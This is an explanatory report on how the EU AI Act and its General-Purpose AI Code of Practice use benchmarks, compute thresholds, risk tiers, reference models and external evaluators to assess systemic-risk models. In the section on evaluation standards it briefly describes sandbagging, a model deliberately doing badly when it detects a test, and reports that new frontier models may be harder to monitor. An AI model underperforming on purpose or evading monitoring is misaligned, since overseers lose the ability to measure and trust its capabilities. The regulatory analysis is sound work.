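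This defence justifies using an index alongside compute, but not replacing compute with it. Developers know their compute before training and can't easily understate it. A provider would also have every reason to complain if its model wrongly scored above an index's threshold, whereas nobody would complain about a dangerous model that scored too low. A regulator could therefore use a high score as a reason to presume that a model belongs in the class, without treating a low score as proof that it doesn't. The Joint Research Centre (2025) likewise presented its six studies, on compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk, as complementary.

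### What would show that an index predicts systemic risk

Researchers would need to measure the danger separately from the index. For example, they could run trials in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without. Cybersecurity experts could check whether a model can break into realistic test networks. The researchers would have to set the index and its threshold before seeing these results. Otherwise, they could adjust the formula until it fitted them.

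The index should also do better than compute. Imagine that experts examine 40 models and find ten that give substantial help with a serious attack (the numbers are invented):

| Rule | Models above the threshold | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark index | 12 | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| Training compute | 20 | 7 of 10 | 13 |

The index looks better, mostly because it has fewer false alarms. The numbers of dangerous models caught differ by only one, which could easily be chance. Even 40 models is a small sample, and many of them would be closely related, so the result would need to be confirmed on models released later.

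ADeLe is an example of this kind of check, though for ordinary test questions. It used the profiles to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Its score is the probability that it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for unfamiliar tasks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for how well an index predicts the dangers covered by the AI Act.

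Real-world harm would be the most direct evidence, but the Act's reporting rules would make it hard to use. Under Article 55, only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. If the Commission relied on those reports, it would have many incidents from models above the threshold and hardly any from models below it, even if the models were equally dangerous. To check whether the threshold was in the right place, it would also have to test a sample of the models below it.

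## What does the Code of Practice do with benchmarks once a model is classified?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers of models in the systemic-risk class use benchmark scores to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's questions and answers, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from over 1,400 participants.

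Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of systemic-risk models. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, uses "model" to mean a model already in that class, though the Act's definitions take precedence. A provider therefore can't use the Code to find out whether its model has high-impact capabilities.

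Following the voluntary Code is not "conclusive evidence" of meeting the Act's obligations, according to the Code's opening objectives as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the whole document. The main benefit of signing is that the Commission focuses on whether a signatory keeps to the Code.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies can withdraw at any time, which may explain the drop. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the strongest open models, are not on the list.

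Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. The disagreement is about how much Article 55 already requires. The article requires state-of-the-art evaluation in a few lines, while the Code specifies details such as how many random samples of a model's answers the AI Office should get.

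According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company does. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright.

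### Testing during training

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release.

The Framework must name "trigger points" at which the provider will run quick, often automated evaluations. The provider chooses and justifies these points, which can depend on training compute, elapsed time, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or which tools it can use. For example, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might test the model after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

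Suppose a developer's previous model scored 40% on a hacking test at the end of training, and its new model scores 41% halfway through training. The developer should then examine the new model more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment early. The quick tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards, so a poorly designed one could miss such a jump.

A provider must complete a full assessment before release, which must always cover the Code's four main systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. The Code names no benchmark for any of these risks, but it lists benchmarks as one possible method, alongside red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. The provider must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* shows why this matters, as it found that popular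 benchmarks contain almost nothing on several of the dangers in the Code.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

For each of the four risks, the provider defines a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

A provider might, for example, set its second cyber tier at solving half of a set of 60 expert hacking tasks, and its third at breaking into a defended test network without human help. A model that solves 27 of the 60 tasks, or 45%, has not reached the second tier on its raw score. But the provider must add a safety margin for uncertainties, including the chance that its tests understate the model's abilities. If scores on its past tests turned out to be about 8 percentage points too low, the model's true level could be 53%, and the provider should treat the tier as reached. The Code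 doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Reaching a tier doesn't by itself block a release. The provider can go ahead if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, given its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards count at this stage, although the Commission disregards them when a provider contests classification. The provider has to test how well they withstand attempts to break them, and show the AI Office the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out.

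Each company also has to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed such forecasts at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At its fourth, on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). These clauses typically let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparable model without them.

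Because companies set their own tiers, two of them could put equally capable models in different tiers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier" and what counts as safe, and that nobody compels providers to disclose that decisions such as when to stop testing are choices. The second objection is a little too strong for signatories, which must describe and justify their trigger points and tiers to the AI Office in an unredacted document. But the public normally gets only a summary, and the Code does not make tiers comparable across companies. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

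### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code's most specific rule about benchmarks lets a provider do less for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that the provider reported to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that was on the market before that date can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment.

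The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

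The provider may ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. Here is how that might work with invented scores:

| Test | Tasks | Reference model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General science | 1,000 | 81% | 76% |
| Coding | 1,000 | 74% | 69% |
| Weapons-related biology | 400 | 58% | 51% |
| Hacking | 120 | 42% | 45% |

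The new model does worse on each of the first three tests, by more than the 95% margin of error. The provider has a good case for lighter treatment on biological risk. On hacking, the new model is 3 points ahead with a margin of error of about 12.5 points, so it could be from about 10 points worse to 16 points better. That margin isn't negligible, even if a provider calls the two scores equal within it. Reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 4,700 hacking tasks.

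In the capability index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for classification, a model can make up for a weak score on one test with a strong score on another. Under the Code's rule, however, one clearly higher score is enough for a model to lose the lighter treatment. That suits a rule about danger, because good translation results don't make a new hacking ability less dangerous.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. But if the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the skipped work.

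*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging" and as one reason the Code focuses on the frontier. The clause is most useful to companies that already have a suitable reference model of their own. A newcomer whose first model is plainly weaker than OpenAI's best usually can't use OpenAI's model as the reference, because it doesn't know enough about how that model works.

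The cybersecurity commitment separately exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, so it is unclear whether a model that is weaker overall but better at coding would be exempt.

### What counts as a good evaluation

The evaluations in a full assessment must meet three standards:

| Standard | Meaning | How a provider might show it |
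| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible in the test setting | Enough questions, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Describing how the test differs from real use, and testing in varied settings |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Replication by outsiders, or giving the AI Office the data and code |

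The Code's rules on elicitation are stricter than those in the index study. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid understating a model's capabilities. Their testing must match what malicious users could achieve, so if such users could plausibly fine-tune a model and connect it to hacking software, testers should too. Providers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it detects a test. This may be getting harder. Uuk noted in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are more difficult to monitor.

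Testing teams need adequate computing power, staff and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Teams also need engineers who can find software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores. Such engineers would probably have caught DeepSeek-R1's failed run in the index study.

The provider sends the AI Office a report containing all the results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With those samples, an official could spot several unfinished answers without rerunning the test.

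### Outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must also evaluate the model, unless it qualifies as a similarly safe model or the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A provider that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. These rules are close to what interface, a think tank, had recommended: external assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search.

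After releasing a model, a provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, or how much access they should get.

During 2026 the AI Office worked on who should qualify as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to discuss the requirements, and 19 organisations took part in an online workshop on 15 July. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.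 An evaluator should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, which is difficult to ensure when the provider often pays for the evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes fairly strict limits on companies' ties to their evaluators. Frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

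The letter is about embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office is taking this up next. In its *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027, the European Commission asks, among other things, whether the access should cover training data and models that only the company uses, and on what grounds a company may redact a report. Access to internal models would go further than classification, which probably doesn't cover them.

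### Two standards for the same kind of score

No comparable rules apply to the scores that help decide whether a model belongs in the class:

| | Scores in a rebuttal | Scores in a full assessment under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tests | Up to the provider | At least state of the art, and suited to the risk |
| Elicitation | No rule | Must match what malicious users could do |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with two exceptions |
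| Samples of the model's answers | Not required | At least five per relevant evaluation |
| Time | Due with the notification, within two weeks | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The weaker standard therefore applies first, and a provider that passes it never has to meet the stronger one. If a company set the limit on answer length too low when testing its model and the Commission accepted the low scores, the company would not have to run the more careful evaluations that might reveal the mistake.

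The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting the extra duties during the review, which offers some protection. If it releases the model in that time, the AI Office should receive fully elicited results to compare with those in the rebuttal.

The difference has a practical reason. Providers often have to notify the Commission before the model exists, and 20 business days of testing wouldn't fit into the two-week notification period. The Commission could still apply the less demanding parts of the Code to rebuttals, such as repeated runs, a description of the test settings and a few random samples. It could also accept a forecast on condition that the provider confirms it with proper tests of the finished model. The AI Office's work on evaluators doesn't address rebuttals, because it concerns the evaluations that providers commission under the Code.

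### If the class grows beyond 15 providers

The experts who led the work on the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside the text. They made this assumption because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover far more than the leading models. The forecast of at least 103 models by the end of 2028 supports the warning, although one provider can have several models.

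More providers would increase demand for qualified evaluators. If 15 models a year each needed an outside evaluation for all four risks, at 20 business days per risk, the work would take 1,200 days, enough to occupy five or six teams full time for a year. A hundred models would need about 36 teams. The rule on similarly safe models would reduce this demand, but mostly for companies with their own reference model. A small company well behind the frontier could end up competing with OpenAI and Google for the same few experts, although the Code allows smaller firms to write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

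As remedies, the drafters suggested that the Commission could update the compute threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. The last option is the quickest because it needs no change to the rules. But the duties would still legally bind every provider in the class, and a later Commission could start enforcing them.

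The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, far more than the Office had working on model evaluations when enforcement began.
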